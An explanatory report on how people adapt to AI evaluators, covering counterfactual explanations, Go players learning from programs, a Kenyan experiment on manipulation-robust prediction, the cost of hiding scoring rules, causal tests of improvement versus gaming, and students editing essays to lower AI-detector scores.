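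Researchers could adapt the caption experiment to measure how well people would use this freedom. They could hide the criteria and show half the writers a grade after every caption, to see how quickly people learn what an AI grader rewards. They would need to analyze the pasted captions separately, since a writer who has another AI write the caption may get a higher grade without learning anything about the grader.

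## Do explanations help people adapt?

People who learn from scores alone have to work out why a score went up or down, and an explanation can save them much of that work. In the first Alien Zoo study, players who were shown feeds that would have worked better did clearly better than players who saw only their own results. But most explanations reveal only part of a rule, and people can follow them successfully without learning the rest.

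### Four kinds of explanation

The report writer's draft scored 52 and needed 60 to pass. A feature-importance explanation would split the 52 into 25 points from length, 15 from vocabulary and 12 from argument. This shows what makes up the score, but not what to change. The writer might take the 12 as a sign that the argument needs work, even though an equal gain in length or vocabulary would raise the score more.

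A counterfactual explanation does name a change. The usual method, as Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer describe it in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (2022), is to search for the altered input x′ that minimises

ℓ(h(x′), y′) + C · θ(x′, x).

Here x is the original input, h is the model and y′ is the result the person wanted. The first term is large if the altered input doesn't produce that result. The second grows with the distance between the altered input and the original, and the constant C sets how much that distance counts.

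The advice depends on how the program measures distance. If it adds up the points of change, the closest passing report is longer and otherwise the same. If it adds up the squares of the changes, several small changes count for less than one large change with the same total, so the closest passing report is longer and also slightly better in vocabulary and argument. Both explanations are correct, and a writer who receives one cannot tell that the other exists.

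The smallest change that would reverse a decision may be one that the person cannot make. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) gives the example of a rejected loan applicant who learns that another $4,000 of income would have secured approval. It notes a growing consensus that the standard measures of a good counterfactual ignore effort and preferences. According to *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026), people generally see counterfactuals as easier to act on than feature importance, especially after a bad result, but a counterfactual that does not fit their needs may be worse than a list of features. Such ratings record whether people think they could act, which *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI* (2024) warns is not the same as being able to act.

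A worked example is an input that the evaluator has accepted, such as a colleague's report that scores 65 overall, with 70 for length, 60 for vocabulary and 60 for argument. The writer can see that this combination passes and that somebody managed to produce it, but not which differences from their own draft mattered. The 20 extra points for length alone would have brought the draft to 62, which is enough to pass without the better vocabulary.

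Finally, an owner can show the model's own reasoning. A game-playing program can display the moves it compared and the play it predicts after each. A language model can write out reasons for a grade, but those reasons may have little to do with how it chose the grade. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) cites earlier work in which language models for the board game Go sometimes gave inaccurate explanations for good moves.

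### The closest change or a realistic one

A program that looks only for the smallest change may propose something unlike any real case. Kuhl and colleagues therefore also tested "plausible" counterfactuals, which must come from the model's training data. Each is in effect a worked example, chosen because it is close to what the person did.

The researchers recruited 100 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and randomly assigned half to see closest counterfactuals and half to see plausible ones. The game again had 12 rounds and five plants, with an explanation after every second round, but packs started at ten aliens and the rule was more forgiving. More leaves of one plant helped if the feed also contained either one or two leaves of a second plant or at least four of a third. The harder version in the first study had required both. After quality checks, the analysis included 40 players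 from the closest group and 34 from the plausible group.

Kuhl and colleagues expected the plausible type to help more, because players would see many realistic feeds and learn what the data looked like. But the players with closest counterfactuals did better late in the game, leading by 0.69 standard deviations in round 11 and 1.10 in round 12. The groups did not differ reliably in the first ten rounds, and the difference averaged over the whole game was not statistically significant. The researchers call for larger follow-up studies.

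The researchers suggest several reasons for the result. A closest counterfactual resembles what the player has just done, so it may seem more believable. It may also make players feel they only just missed, which motivates people to improve. Larger differences take more effort to process. Because the players knew nothing about alien diets, a typical feed meant no more to them than an unusual one. The experiment did not test these reasons separately. Another likely reason is that a small change shows which leaf mattered, whereas a feed that differs in four plants does not.

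Loan applicants might respond differently, since they have some idea of what normal incomes and debts look like. Also, the players could make any change they liked, but applicants cannot become younger, and a change in their income affects their savings too.

### Redrawing sketches for a classifier

People can know what to submit without knowing how to produce it. Schneider (2020), in *Humans learn too*, combined altered inputs with instructions for making them. Schneider trained a model to recognise sketches of 30 kinds of object, then kept the model fixed while a program altered the sketches.

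The program has three aims, and a loss (a number to keep low) measures each of them:

- **Accuracy.** The classifier loss is high when the model gives a low probability to the right object.
- **Effort.** The effort loss is the total distance the hand travels, including movements between strokes.
- **Similarity.** When the program moves points, the loss adds up how far each point has moved. When it deletes lines, the loss is the change in the total length of visible line.

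The program moves points by minimising a weighted sum of the three losses. It tries deleting, reordering or reversing strokes one change at a time, and keeps the changes that serve the chosen aim, either accuracy or effort. A change must also keep distortion within a limit, usually 20%, and leave a recognisable sketch recognisable.

The aims conflict because a sketch with fewer lines takes less effort but gives the model less information. Without the similarity requirement, the program would push everyone towards the same ideal drawing. Schneider wanted to avoid that because small changes are probably easier to learn and differences between people have value.

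In computer tests, the model recognised 89.7% of the original sketches. Deleting lines and then reordering and reversing strokes raised this to 98.0%. Reordering and reversing strokes alone raised it to 96.1%. The model receives a sketch as a sequence of pen movements, so its answer can depend on the order and direction of the strokes, which people can't see in the finished picture.

Schneider then asked 200 people on Mechanical Turk to copy other people's sketches by following numbered strokes and arrows. Each person copied five sketches, once in the original version and once in the altered one. The model recognised 54% of the copies of originals and 68% of the copies of altered sketches. Copying an original took 23.2 seconds on average, and copying an altered version took 1.7 seconds less, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

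Half of the original drawings were included because the model had misclassified them, so the gain would probably be smaller for ordinary drawings. The participants also had the instructions in front of them throughout, and never had to draw the same object again without help. The study therefore shows that people can reproduce by hand what the program worked out, but not whether they learned anything from doing so.

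### What Go players learned from programs

Professional Go players have spent years learning from a model's evaluations. In Go, two players take turns placing stones to surround territory, and programs now play far better than any human. Players use these programs more as teachers than as evaluators, since they earn their living by winning matches and cannot consult a program during one. After a match, they can have a program score every move they made.

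*Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) analysed 1.3 million moves that Korean professional Go players made between January 2014 and March 2020. For each move, it used the program Leela Zero to estimate the player's chance of winning after the actual move and after the program's preferred move. The difference is the "Human-AI Gap". If the player's move leaves a 47% chance of winning and the program's move would have left 50%, the gap is 3 percentage points. The average gap was about 3.5 percentage points.

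Two events divide the period. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Players could study AlphaGo's moves but not how it had chosen them. In October 2017 Leela Zero became freely available, and analysis tools soon followed. For any position, these tools showed several promising moves, the chance of winning after each, the moves likely to follow, and how much worse other moves were.

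The gap hardly changed after AlphaGo's victory but narrowed clearly once the open tools arrived. Almost all of the improvement was in the first 50 moves, with none visible between moves 51 and 140. Shin and colleagues suggest that middle-game positions may be too complex, and vary too much between matches, for players to draw general lessons.

Players doing South Korea's compulsory military service provided a comparison group because they had little access to AI. After the open tools arrived, the gap fell by 0.278 percentage points more among other players than among those serving. Between AlphaGo and the arrival of those tools, the difference was 0.076 points, which was not statistically significant. Military service had no significant effect on the gap before AlphaGo, so service itself probably does not explain the later difference.

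Shin and colleagues conclude that players learned from the AI's reasoning and not from its moves alone. The timing and the comparison group are good evidence that players learned from the tools, but not of which part helped. The tools also gave a numerical score for any move a player wanted to test, in private and with little effort, whereas players could not use AlphaGo to analyse their own games. Players may also have needed time to absorb AlphaGo's moves. The 0.076 estimate is imprecise too. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 0.34 points to a rise of about 0.18, so AlphaGo's moves could have helped as much as the tools did later. An experiment could settle the question by giving some players only the winning chances and others the expected continuations as well.

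Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023) found a similar improvement in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, but they describe AI as giving feedback on whether a choice is good without explaining why. Across 749,190 moves from 2015 to 2019, the gap fell by 30.5% from an average of 2.47 percentage points, and younger players improved more. Players also chose the program's top move more often, which might mean they had memorised its openings. Memorising cannot be the whole explanation, because *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), which covers 5.8 million moves, found that quality also rose on moves that differed from the AI's choice.

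*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly the different parts of the board depend on one another in professional games from 1980 to 2026. This interdependence is high in games between strong programs. In professional games it began to rise around 2008, well before AlphaGo, and peaked between 2016 and 2019, so this longer record makes it harder to credit the change to any single event. Human error rates still climb through the late middle game as fights accumulate, while those of programs seem to stay low. Players have apparently moved towards the programs' style without becoming as good at handling the positions it produces.

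Chess research has come closer to teaching ideas instead of moves. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), researchers extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess. They gave four of the world's top grandmasters example positions along with parts of the program's search. All four then performed better than they had at the start. With only four people, it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the concepts rather than practice.

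### Better results without understanding

People who score better may not have understood the model. In the second Alien Zoo study, players who saw closest counterfactuals grew larger packs than the other group. When asked afterwards which of the five plants mattered, they were right about 2.85 plants on average, compared with 3.21 for the other group and 2.5 for guessing. The difference between the groups could be chance, but only the group with the smaller packs did reliably better than guessing.

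The rule of the game shows how this can happen. Suppose a player feeds the aliens five leaves of the plant that makes the pack grow, none of the second plant and three of the third. The explanation shows that one more leaf of the third plant would have worked. The player adds it, the pack grows, and they repeat that feed until the game ends, never discovering that a leaf of the second plant would have worked just as well. If the feed also contained two leaves of a plant that made no difference, they may go on believing that it mattered.

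A better test of understanding is to ask people what the model would do with new cases. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019) did this in *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, with 199 people and a model that decided on graduate school applications. They hid the names of some attributes so that people could not just assume that higher grades help. People who could change an applicant's details and see how the decision changed answered about two more of the 12 questions correctly than people who browsed fixed examples. People who were shown how the attributes added up to the decision answered about one more correctly, but did not feel that they understood more. Even the group with both forms of help averaged only about 7.5 correct answers, compared with 4.6 for people who saw just a list of attributes.

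Explanations in words can be especially misleading, because a fluent reason may apply only to the case at hand. Chess engines are "silent experts" (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026, *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*), so players may ask a language model to explain an engine's choice. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, asked eight language models for features that were present after a good move and absent after a weaker one, and checked those features on new positions. One feature, that Black had a pawn on a particular square, fitted the examples but was also present in very similar positions where the advantage had gone. On a scale where a perfectly reliable feature would score 100%, the models averaged between 3% and 17%.

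A method that first collects general chess ideas raised one model's average from 3.1% to 29.6%. Fifteen titled chess players preferred this method's explanations in about 60% of 232 choices, though an even split is within the margin of error. If titled players have trouble telling a general idea from a coincidence, a student reading an AI's comments on an essay will probably find it even harder. Press and Golubev did not test whether the explanations matched the engine's reasoning, and an explanation can help someone play better even if it doesn't match.

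A faithful explanation has a different drawback when the evaluator is flawed, because it teaches the flaw. A Go player who follows a strong program's advice usually plays a better move, because the program's estimate is close to the player's goal of winning. The report writer's evaluator, however, rewards length. If its explanations always name the fewest points of change, every writer with enough room to add length will get the same accurate advice to write more. The company could stop the explanations from mentioning length, and they would tend to recommend a richer vocabulary instead. But the rule would still reward length, and writers who compared their scores would soon find that out.

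## What happens when people can see the whole rule?

An owner can also publish the whole rule, so people don't have to infer the weights from scores or individual explanations. Many owners refuse because they expect people to game any rule they can read. Whether secrecy makes an evaluator more accurate depends on how well people use a published rule and on what they do when they have to guess.

### Paid to look like a high earner

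Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, compared hidden and published rules in a field experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya. Each participant installed an app that recorded their calls, texts and other phone use. The researchers modelled the app on lenders that use such data to set credit limits. Financial regulations prevented them from making loans, so the app paid people each week based on predictions about them, such as their income or intelligence.

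The researchers first recorded ordinary phone use, without incentives, and compared it with the participants' survey answers. For income, LASSO, a standard method that keeps only the most useful features, produced a rule with three features. The payment started at about 301 Kenyan shillings, rose by 0.625 for each call made and 0.065 for each text received, and fell by 0.395 for each text sent. A shilling was worth about one US cent.

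In the last weeks of the study, the app offered people up to 1,000 shillings if it guessed that they were high earners. Some saw only this offer, while others also saw the payment formula in words, with sliders that calculated the payment for any amount of phone use. People in focus groups had trouble with decimals, so the app rounded the weights and quoted amounts such as 5 shillings for every 10 calls (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026, online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*).

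In the 2020 version of their analysis, Björkegren and colleagues estimated how weekly phone use differed from ordinary weeks (standard errors in brackets):

| | Calls made | Texts sent | Texts received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment for each, in shillings | +0.625 | −0.395 | +0.065 |
| Change with the rule hidden | −6.6 (9.9) | +14.4 (16.4) | +12.0 (20.6) |
| Change with the rule shown | +11.8 (9.1) | −15.7 (15.0) | −11.9 (18.8) |

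People who had to guess the rule made fewer calls and sent more texts, both of which lowered their payment. People who saw the rule did the opposite. But every estimate is less than one and a half standard errors from zero, so none is enough on its own to show that behaviour changed.

The results across all the traits the app rewarded are firmer. In the 2025 version, about 75% of the estimated changes went in the rewarded direction when people saw the rule, compared with 38.5% when they did not. With the rule hidden, 14.0% of the estimates were significantly in the rewarded direction and 21.1% significantly in the opposite one. Chance alone would produce about 2.5% of each. People who knew only the name of the trait apparently did respond, but often guessed wrong.

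These participants probably knew more about gaming the rule than most borrowers do. When participants joined, the researchers discussed with them how to change different kinds of phone use, to imitate what people might learn on their own over time. Someone who only reads a published rule might respond less.

### Predicting how people will respond

Suppose a person would naturally make x calls a week, and each call adds β to their payment. Making x* calls instead costs them ½c(x* − x)² in effort and money, so each further call costs more than the last. Another call is worth making as long as its payment, β, is more than its extra cost, which is c(x* − x). The two are equal when

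x* = x + β/c.

With several features, β becomes a list of weights and c becomes a matrix C, a table that also records whether changing one feature makes another easier or harder to change. The formula is then x* = x + C⁻¹β. Björkegren and colleagues could not estimate these links between features precisely, so they set them to zero. In their model, each feature therefore changes by its weight divided by its cost.

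To measure how hard each behaviour was to change, the researchers spent several weeks paying people for single behaviours at random rates, such as 12 shillings for each incoming call. The number of texts people sent was easier to change (c = 0.035) than the number of calls they made (c = 0.48). The income rule should therefore lead a typical person to send about 11 fewer texts (0.395 / 0.035) and make 1.3 more calls (0.625 / 0.48). The estimates in the table are too imprecise to confirm or rule out changes of this size.

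The formula predicts that doubling the payment doubles the change in behaviour. This was roughly true in the experiment, although people responded less to penalties than to rewards.

### A rule that allows for gaming

LASSO fits its weights to people's natural behaviour. Apart from a penalty that keeps the weights small, it minimises the average of

(y − α − βx)²,

where y is the payment a person ought to receive and α is the starting amount. Björkegren and colleagues' robust rule puts the predicted response in place of the natural behaviour:

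(y − α − β(x + β/c))².

The weight β now appears twice because it determines both how much a call is worth and how many calls people make. For each set of weights it tries, the program calculates how people would respond and then how accurate the payments would be.

Gaming adds β²/c to a person's payment. If everyone had the same c, the owner could subtract that amount from α and lose no accuracy. But the researchers estimated that participants at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as those at the 10th. A rule with large weights on easily changed features therefore overpays skilled gamers and underpays everyone else.

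The gain from gaming grows with the square of the weight, so a smaller weight reduces this error quickly. The robust income rule cut the penalty for each text sent from 0.395 to 0.107 shillings, so a typical person who sends fewer texts gains about 0.3 shillings instead of about 4.5. The rule gave no weight to texts received, added a small penalty for evening texts, and kept most of the weight on calls.

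Owners who worry about gaming often drop easily changed features. That discards useful information about people, and in the researchers' simulations the robust rule did better than dropping them. The robust rule may even give more weight to an easily changed feature if the people who find it easiest to change are the ones the owner wants to reward.

Retraining is the other common remedy. In a simulation designed to make gaming severe, a standard rule had an average squared error of 0.25 on natural behaviour and 4,198 once people responded to it. Each retraining fitted a new rule to the behaviour produced by the last one, but people then adapted again, and the weights were still oscillating after 1,000 rounds. The robust rule had a higher error than the standard one on natural behaviour, at 7.27, but an error of only 6.86 after people responded.

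### What disclosure cost

The experiment tested both kinds of rule on real people. The researchers measured how far each payment was from what the person should have received, and calculated the root mean square, an average that gives extra weight to large errors. Across all the traits, the errors were:

| | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weeks, no incentive | $3.66 | $3.74 |
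| Rule hidden | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Rule shown | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Showing people the standard rule raised its error by 23%. If the owner had switched to the robust rule and disclosed it, the error would have risen by 9.3%, from $3.78 to $4.13. That is about 11% higher than the robust rule's error when hidden. In the 2020 version of the analysis, which covered three traits, disclosure raised the error by 23% with the standard rule and by about 8% with a switch to the robust one.

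Disclosure may usually increase error by less than this. According to the 2026 appendix, the researchers chose traits partly because the two rules differed enough to compare, which favours traits whose standard rules are easy to game. For income alone, showing the standard rule raised its error by less than 4%, and showing the robust rule slightly lowered its error. These groups had fewer than 100 person-weeks each, too few to tell whether one rule did better than the other.

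The app also predicted income poorly to begin with. Ten measures of phone use together explained less than 3% of the variation in income, so paying everyone the same amount would have been almost as accurate.

An owner can estimate the loss from disclosing a rule before disclosing it, because the calculation needs only people's natural behaviour and how hard that behaviour is to change. The model predicted a loss of 9.8% for the robust rule, close to the actual 9.3%. It greatly overestimated the standard rule's error, predicting $7.78 when the actual figure was $4.64.

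Measuring those costs by experiment takes months, so the researchers also asked 171 people, mostly online workers, to guess how Kenyans would respond to various payments. One respondent pointed out that a person paid for each second of a call could ring a friend and leave the line open all day. The guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. Rules based on the guesses would still have improved predicted accuracy considerably for income, but they would have made almost no difference for intelligence.

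### Misreading a published rule

The Kenyan participants had sliders that did the arithmetic, but people who see only a list of weights have to work out for themselves where to put their effort. Ebrahimi and colleagues tested how well 100 US participants could do this. They asked each participant to advise a relative who had ten hours to prepare a college application, and gave the participant a bar graph of the weight an AI system assigned to each part. Each of the first four hours spent on a part raised its score by 5 points, each of the next four by 2.5, and each further hour by 1.

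Some participants saw two features, the résumé and the cover letter, while others also saw an interview and a LinkedIn profile. The researchers also varied whether the weights were similar or unequal, and counted how many people found the best plan:

| Rule shown | Best plan | All ten hours on one feature | Other mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, similar weights | 21 | 0 | 6 |
| Four features, similar weights | 14 | 1 | 10 |
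| Two features, unequal weights | 5 | 3 | 16 |
| Four features, unequal weights | 1 | 1 | 22 |

With two unequal weights, the best plan was to spend eight hours on the résumé and two on the cover letter, but on average people spent 2.1 hours too few on the résumé. With four weights, the best plan was to spend eight hours on the interview and none on the LinkedIn profile, but on average people spent 4.1 hours too few on the interview and 1.8 hours on the profile. Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude that most people underrate the most important feature and overrate the least important one, and that complexity makes this worse.

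Some participants may have read the weights correctly and made a different mistake. The best plan required noticing that a fifth hour on an important feature, which adds only 2.5 points, can be worth more than a first hour on a minor one, which adds 5. The researchers also suggest that people may dislike leaving any feature untouched. When the weights were similar, the people who went wrong put too much time into the résumé, which had the lowest starting score, even though they could see the complete rule.

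A similar mistake could cost the report writer a pass. When costs grow with the square of the change and are the same for every feature, the cheapest way to close a gap in the score is to change the features by

δ = gap × w / ‖w‖²,

where w is the list of weights and ‖w‖² is the sum of their squares. For the draft that is 8 points short, ‖w‖² is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. This gives the earlier answer of 10.5 points of length, 6.3 of vocabulary and 4.2 of argument, and a score of exactly 60.

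Suppose the writer sees the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 but acts as if they were 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The writer thinks the draft scores 53 instead of 52 and needs 7 more points to reach 60. With the mistaken weights, ‖w‖² is 0.34, so the writer adds 8.2 points of length, 6.2 of vocabulary and 6.2 of argument. The actual score is 59.2, and the report fails.

The company could have prevented this by telling the writer that the draft scored 52. The writer would then have known that the gap was 8 and, even with the same misjudged weights, would have added 9.4, 7.1 and 7.1 points and passed with 60.2. This would have taken about 12% more effort than necessary. People who misread a rule can therefore still do well if they know their score.

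When people misread a rule, they can hurt its owner too. Ebrahimi and colleagues show that misreading helps the owner when most of the people who fall short because of it are unqualified, since they would otherwise have gamed their way in. But if most of them are qualified, the owner would be better off if people understood the rule well enough to game it properly.

### The price of opacity

Secrecy can do the same kind of damage. When the company in the earlier example raised its pass mark to 70, good writers with honest scores between 60 and 70 had to pad their reports too. Padding was worthwhile only up to a gain of 10 points, and they could not judge how much to pad without knowing the rule.

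Suppose the company keeps the new pass mark of 70 secret and writers believe it is 68. Those with honest scores between 60 and 68 pad their reports up to 68 and fail. Those between 68 and 70 think they have already passed, so they change nothing and also fail. This two-point error makes the company reject every good writer with an honest score between 60 and 70. If writers had believed the pass mark was 72, only the good writers between 60 and 62 would have failed, because they would have thought passing took more padding than it was worth.

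Ghalme and colleagues define the price of opacity as

err(f, f̂) − err(f, f).

Here f is the owner's classifier and f̂ is what people believe it to be. The first term is the share of people f misclassifies after they adapt to f̂, and the second is the share it misclassifies after they adapt to f itself. A positive price means disclosing the rule would make the owner's classifications more accurate.

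They prove that secrecy increases the total number of mistakes whenever it changes the results of more than twice as many people as the disclosed rule would misjudge. Suppose the disclosed rule would misjudge 50 people out of 1,000, and secrecy changes the results of 120. At most 50 of those changes can correct a mistake, so at least 70 must create one, and the total rises by at least 20.

"Strategic Classification in the Dark" measures how much a classifier's error rises when its rule is hidden from the people it classifies. In one simulation, the error was still about 30 percentage points higher even when people's beliefs about the rule were almost exactly right. The paper also used 20,222 loan records from Prosper, a lending platform, to simulate applicants who learned the rule from other people's results. Hiding the rule raised the error by about 9 percentage points when applicants saw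 few results, and still by about 4 when they saw 4,096.

Applicants with few contacts are harmed more because they have less to learn from. In one simulated case, a woman would have been approved if she had changed nothing. But nearly everyone she knew on the platform had been rejected, so she misjudged the rule, changed her details and was rejected too.

These results assume that the owner sets the threshold for people who know the rule and then keeps the rule secret. An owner who knew what people believed about the rule could train the classifier for those beliefs instead. Secrecy can also help the owner if wrong guesses about the rule keep out more unqualified people than qualified ones.

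### Hiding a rule that keeps changing

An owner who often revises the rule might expect secrecy to work better, since people would always be learning an old version. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, analyse an owner who judges people one after another and can change the rule each time. People know the earlier rules but not the current one, as applicants may know a university's past cut-off scores. They respond to a weighted average of the earlier rules, where a rule's weight is multiplied by γ, a number between 0 and 1, for each step back in time. People rely almost entirely on the most recent rule they know when γ is close to 0, and give all the earlier rules nearly equal weight when it is close to 1.

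Shao and colleagues prove that keeping the rule secret, rather than disclosing it, can multiply the owner's worst-case number of mistakes by roughly 1/(1 − γ) or by k, depending on the case. If γ is 0.9, the first factor is 10. The second factor, k, is the largest number of different starting profiles that people could change into the same final profile.

The factor k arises because the owner sees people's features only after they have changed them. When the rule is disclosed, someone who cannot pass has no reason to change anything, so the owner sees their true features and can learn from them. When the rule is secret, the same person may change their features to fit a rule that no longer applies, and the resulting profile could have come from any of k starting points. This problem is worse when people have long memories, because they keep responding to rules the owner has already dropped.

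These results are for the worst possible sequence of people, and they cover only owners who learn without randomness. The proof also assumes that some rule would judge everyone correctly once they had adapted to it. An owner who already had that rule could keep using it and make no mistakes, so in this model the harm from secrecy occurs while the owner is still learning.

### Why secrecy worked in Kenya

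In the Kenyan experiment, both rules were more accurate when hidden, which seems to contradict this theory. One likely reason is that the hidden rules stayed secret. People with a hidden rule learned what they had earned only after the week ended, and the researchers never gave anyone a hidden rule for a trait whose formula that person had already seen. With so little information, people's guesses did little harm to the rules' accuracy, and the standard rule's error when hidden was only about 3% higher than in ordinary weeks.

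Lenders cannot count on people not knowing how their algorithms work. Björkegren and colleagues cite a news report about a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to study a lender's decisions for several months, worked out its algorithm, and took $30,000 in one day.

The Kenyan rules also had no pass mark. Payments rose or fell a little with each call or text, so a high earner who ignored the offer still received nearly what the rule would normally pay them. The robust rule reduced the effect of gaming mainly through smaller weights, and people who deserved a high payment did not have to game it. In Ghalme and colleagues' model, by contrast, the owner has raised the pass mark, and some qualified people fail if they do nothing or change the wrong thing.

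Secrecy is therefore most likely to help a rule's owner when people can learn very little about the rule, and when those who deserve a good result will get one without adapting. If a bank approves loans above a cut-off score and its applicants have years to compare results, its situation is closer to the one in the theory than to the one in the experiment.

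## Does adapting improve the work or only the score?

A school or an employer may want an evaluator to help people get better at the work as well as score it accurately. Accurate scoring doesn't guarantee improvement. If every writer padded their reports by the same amount, the employer could still rank the reports correctly, but they would all be longer and no better.

### The causal test

*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) distinguishes improvement from gaming by whether the behaviour people change affects the quality the evaluator is trying to predict. In the paper's example, a software company screens job applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects, and applicants who find this out contribute more. If contributing teaches people to program, the extra work makes them more skilled, which is improvement. If skilled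 programmers tend to contribute more but contributing doesn't build skill, the extra work raises only the score, which is gaming. Data on past applicants can look the same in both cases, because skilled applicants have more contributions either way.

The improvement that a rule f produces is then

I(f) = average target after people respond to f − average target before.

Miller and colleagues say that a rule encourages improvement if I(f) is above zero, and gaming otherwise. But I(f) is an average, so it can be above zero even when the rule makes many reports worse. For example, if a rule makes 60 reports better by 5 points and 40 reports worse by 5 points, I(f) is +1.

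An owner might conclude that a rule should use only features that cause the target. But exam marks do not cause knowledge, and exams still make students study. Miller and colleagues show how this works with a model that fits the exam case. Studying (x) raises knowledge, knowledge raises the mark (z), and the rule rewards only the mark. Changing x by a and z by b costs

½(C₁₁a² + 2C₁₂ab + C₂₂b²),

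and the student's best response changes x by −C₁₂ if the costs are scaled so that C₁₁C₂₂ − C₁₂² = 1. C₁₂ is negative when studying makes a higher mark easier to get. If it is −0.5, average knowledge rises by 0.5. If it is +0.5, perhaps because studying leaves less time for memorising model answers, students study less and knowledge falls by 0.5. The same rule can therefore encourage improvement or gaming, depending on what people find easiest.

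### Rewarding the right effort

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, work out when a scoring rule can make useful effort people's best choice. They imagine a teacher who grades students on a test and homework. Students can study, cheat on the test or copy the homework from the internet. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to each mark, an hour of cheating adds 3 only to the test mark, and an hour of copying adds 3 only to the homework mark.

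An hour of studying adds 2 points to each of a student's test and homework marks, while an hour of cheating adds 3 to the test mark alone and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework mark alone. If the test is the whole grade, cheating raises the grade fastest. But if the test and the homework each count for half, studying still adds 2 points an hour to the grade, while cheating or copying adds only 1.5. Studying is the best choice as long as each mark counts for between one-third and two-thirds of the grade.

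The teacher can find out whether any such weighting exists by adding up how long it takes to get the same marks as an hour of studying by cheating and copying instead. Here it takes 40 minutes of each, or 80 minutes in total. That is longer than an hour, so some weighting can make studying worthwhile. If studying added only 1 point to each mark, a student could get the same marks with 20 minutes of cheating and 20 of copying, and have 20 minutes left over. No grading scheme that rewards higher marks could then make studying worthwhile.

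Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that a simple weighted sum can bring about any division of effort that a more complicated rule can, provided the complicated rule rewards higher marks. A complex model may predict quality more accurately, but in this theory a readable rule can encourage any good effort that the complex model can. The result assumes that people know the rule and respond to it perfectly, which few of Ebrahimi and colleagues' participants did. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the approach to people who do not fully understand the rule or how the features affect one another.

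The company that scores reports can use the same reasoning. Suppose a report's quality depends only on its argument. Under the original weights, the writer can pass by padding the report alone, without improving it. The company could instead weight length and vocabulary at 0.2 each and argument at 0.6. The same draft would then score 10 + 10 + 36 = 56, 4 points short of passing.

| | Original weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | New weights (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) |
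|---|---|---|
| Score of the draft | 52 | 56 |
| Points of length needed to pass | 16 | 20 |
| Points of vocabulary needed to pass | 26.7 | 20 |
| Points of argument needed to pass | 40 | 6.7 |

If raising any feature by one point takes the same effort, the easiest way to pass is now to improve the argument. If each further point takes more effort than the last, the writer adds about 1.8 points of length, 1.8 of vocabulary and 5.5 of argument. Under the original weights, the same writer would have improved the argument by 4.2 points and put in nearly five times as much effort overall.

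The new weights stop working if adding a point of argument takes more than three times as much effort as adding a point of length, because padding is then once again the easier way to raise the score. *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (2026) describes the general condition from earlier research: a rule can encourage improvement only if some way of improving raises the score more, for the same effort, than every way of gaming it.

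The argument score is also a proxy. If the evaluator recognises an argument by words such as "therefore" and "because", writers can raise a weak report's argument score by scattering these words through it. Each point gained this way would add three times as much to the overall score as it did under the original weights.

### Why the owner has to know what causes quality

The company could choose better weights only because it knew that argument mattered and length did not. It might not have learned this from its past reports. If careful writers write longer reports, a model trained on those reports will give length a large weight, even though adding length does not improve a report.

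Miller and colleagues prove that an owner cannot avoid this problem with a cleverer training method. Suppose a program could find a rule that encourages improvement whenever one exists. Researchers who knew that length and quality were linked could use it to look for a rule that raises quality when people can change only length. Length affects quality if the program finds such a rule, and quality affects length if it doesn't. Repeating this for every linked pair of features would reveal the direction of cause and effect throughout the data. Observational data alone generally can't reveal those directions, so no such program can work from that data alone. The proof assumes that changing a cause can always improve its effect.

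The company could get the missing knowledge by running an experiment in which it asks randomly chosen writers to make their reports longer and has experts compare the results. Guessing is risky even when a link seems obvious. Miller and colleagues mention employers who reward punctuality to raise productivity, which did not work in the research they cite.

A designer needs less causal knowledge to limit gaming than to encourage improvement. The robust rule in the Kenyan experiment reduced what people could gain by changing their phone use, but making more calls would not have raised anyone's income.

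### Students and AI-text detectors

AI-text detectors are models that estimate whether a language model wrote a text. Schools use them to check who wrote an essay, but the score is based only on the text, using proxies such as vocabulary and sentence structure. If a student wrote every word, no edit can make the essay more their own work, so any change they make to lower the score is gaming in the causal sense. Calling it gaming is not necessarily a criticism, and Miller and colleagues cite research arguing that people can have legitimate reasons to seek control over a rule used to judge them.

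Several students have described making such changes. In *Students are learning to write for AI detectors, not for humans*, Jacobs reports that a checker on a school laptop rated one student's essay 18% AI-written. The score fell to zero after the student replaced "devoid" with "without". In GovTech's *I Dumbed Down My Essay to Avoid Appearance of AI*, a student whose original paper scored 38% recalls swapping words for "less intelligent synonyms". Techdirt (2026) quotes the writing instructor Dadland Maye on a student who started using AI tools only after hearing that em dashes might trigger detectors. The student then ran her own writing through the tools to see how it would register.

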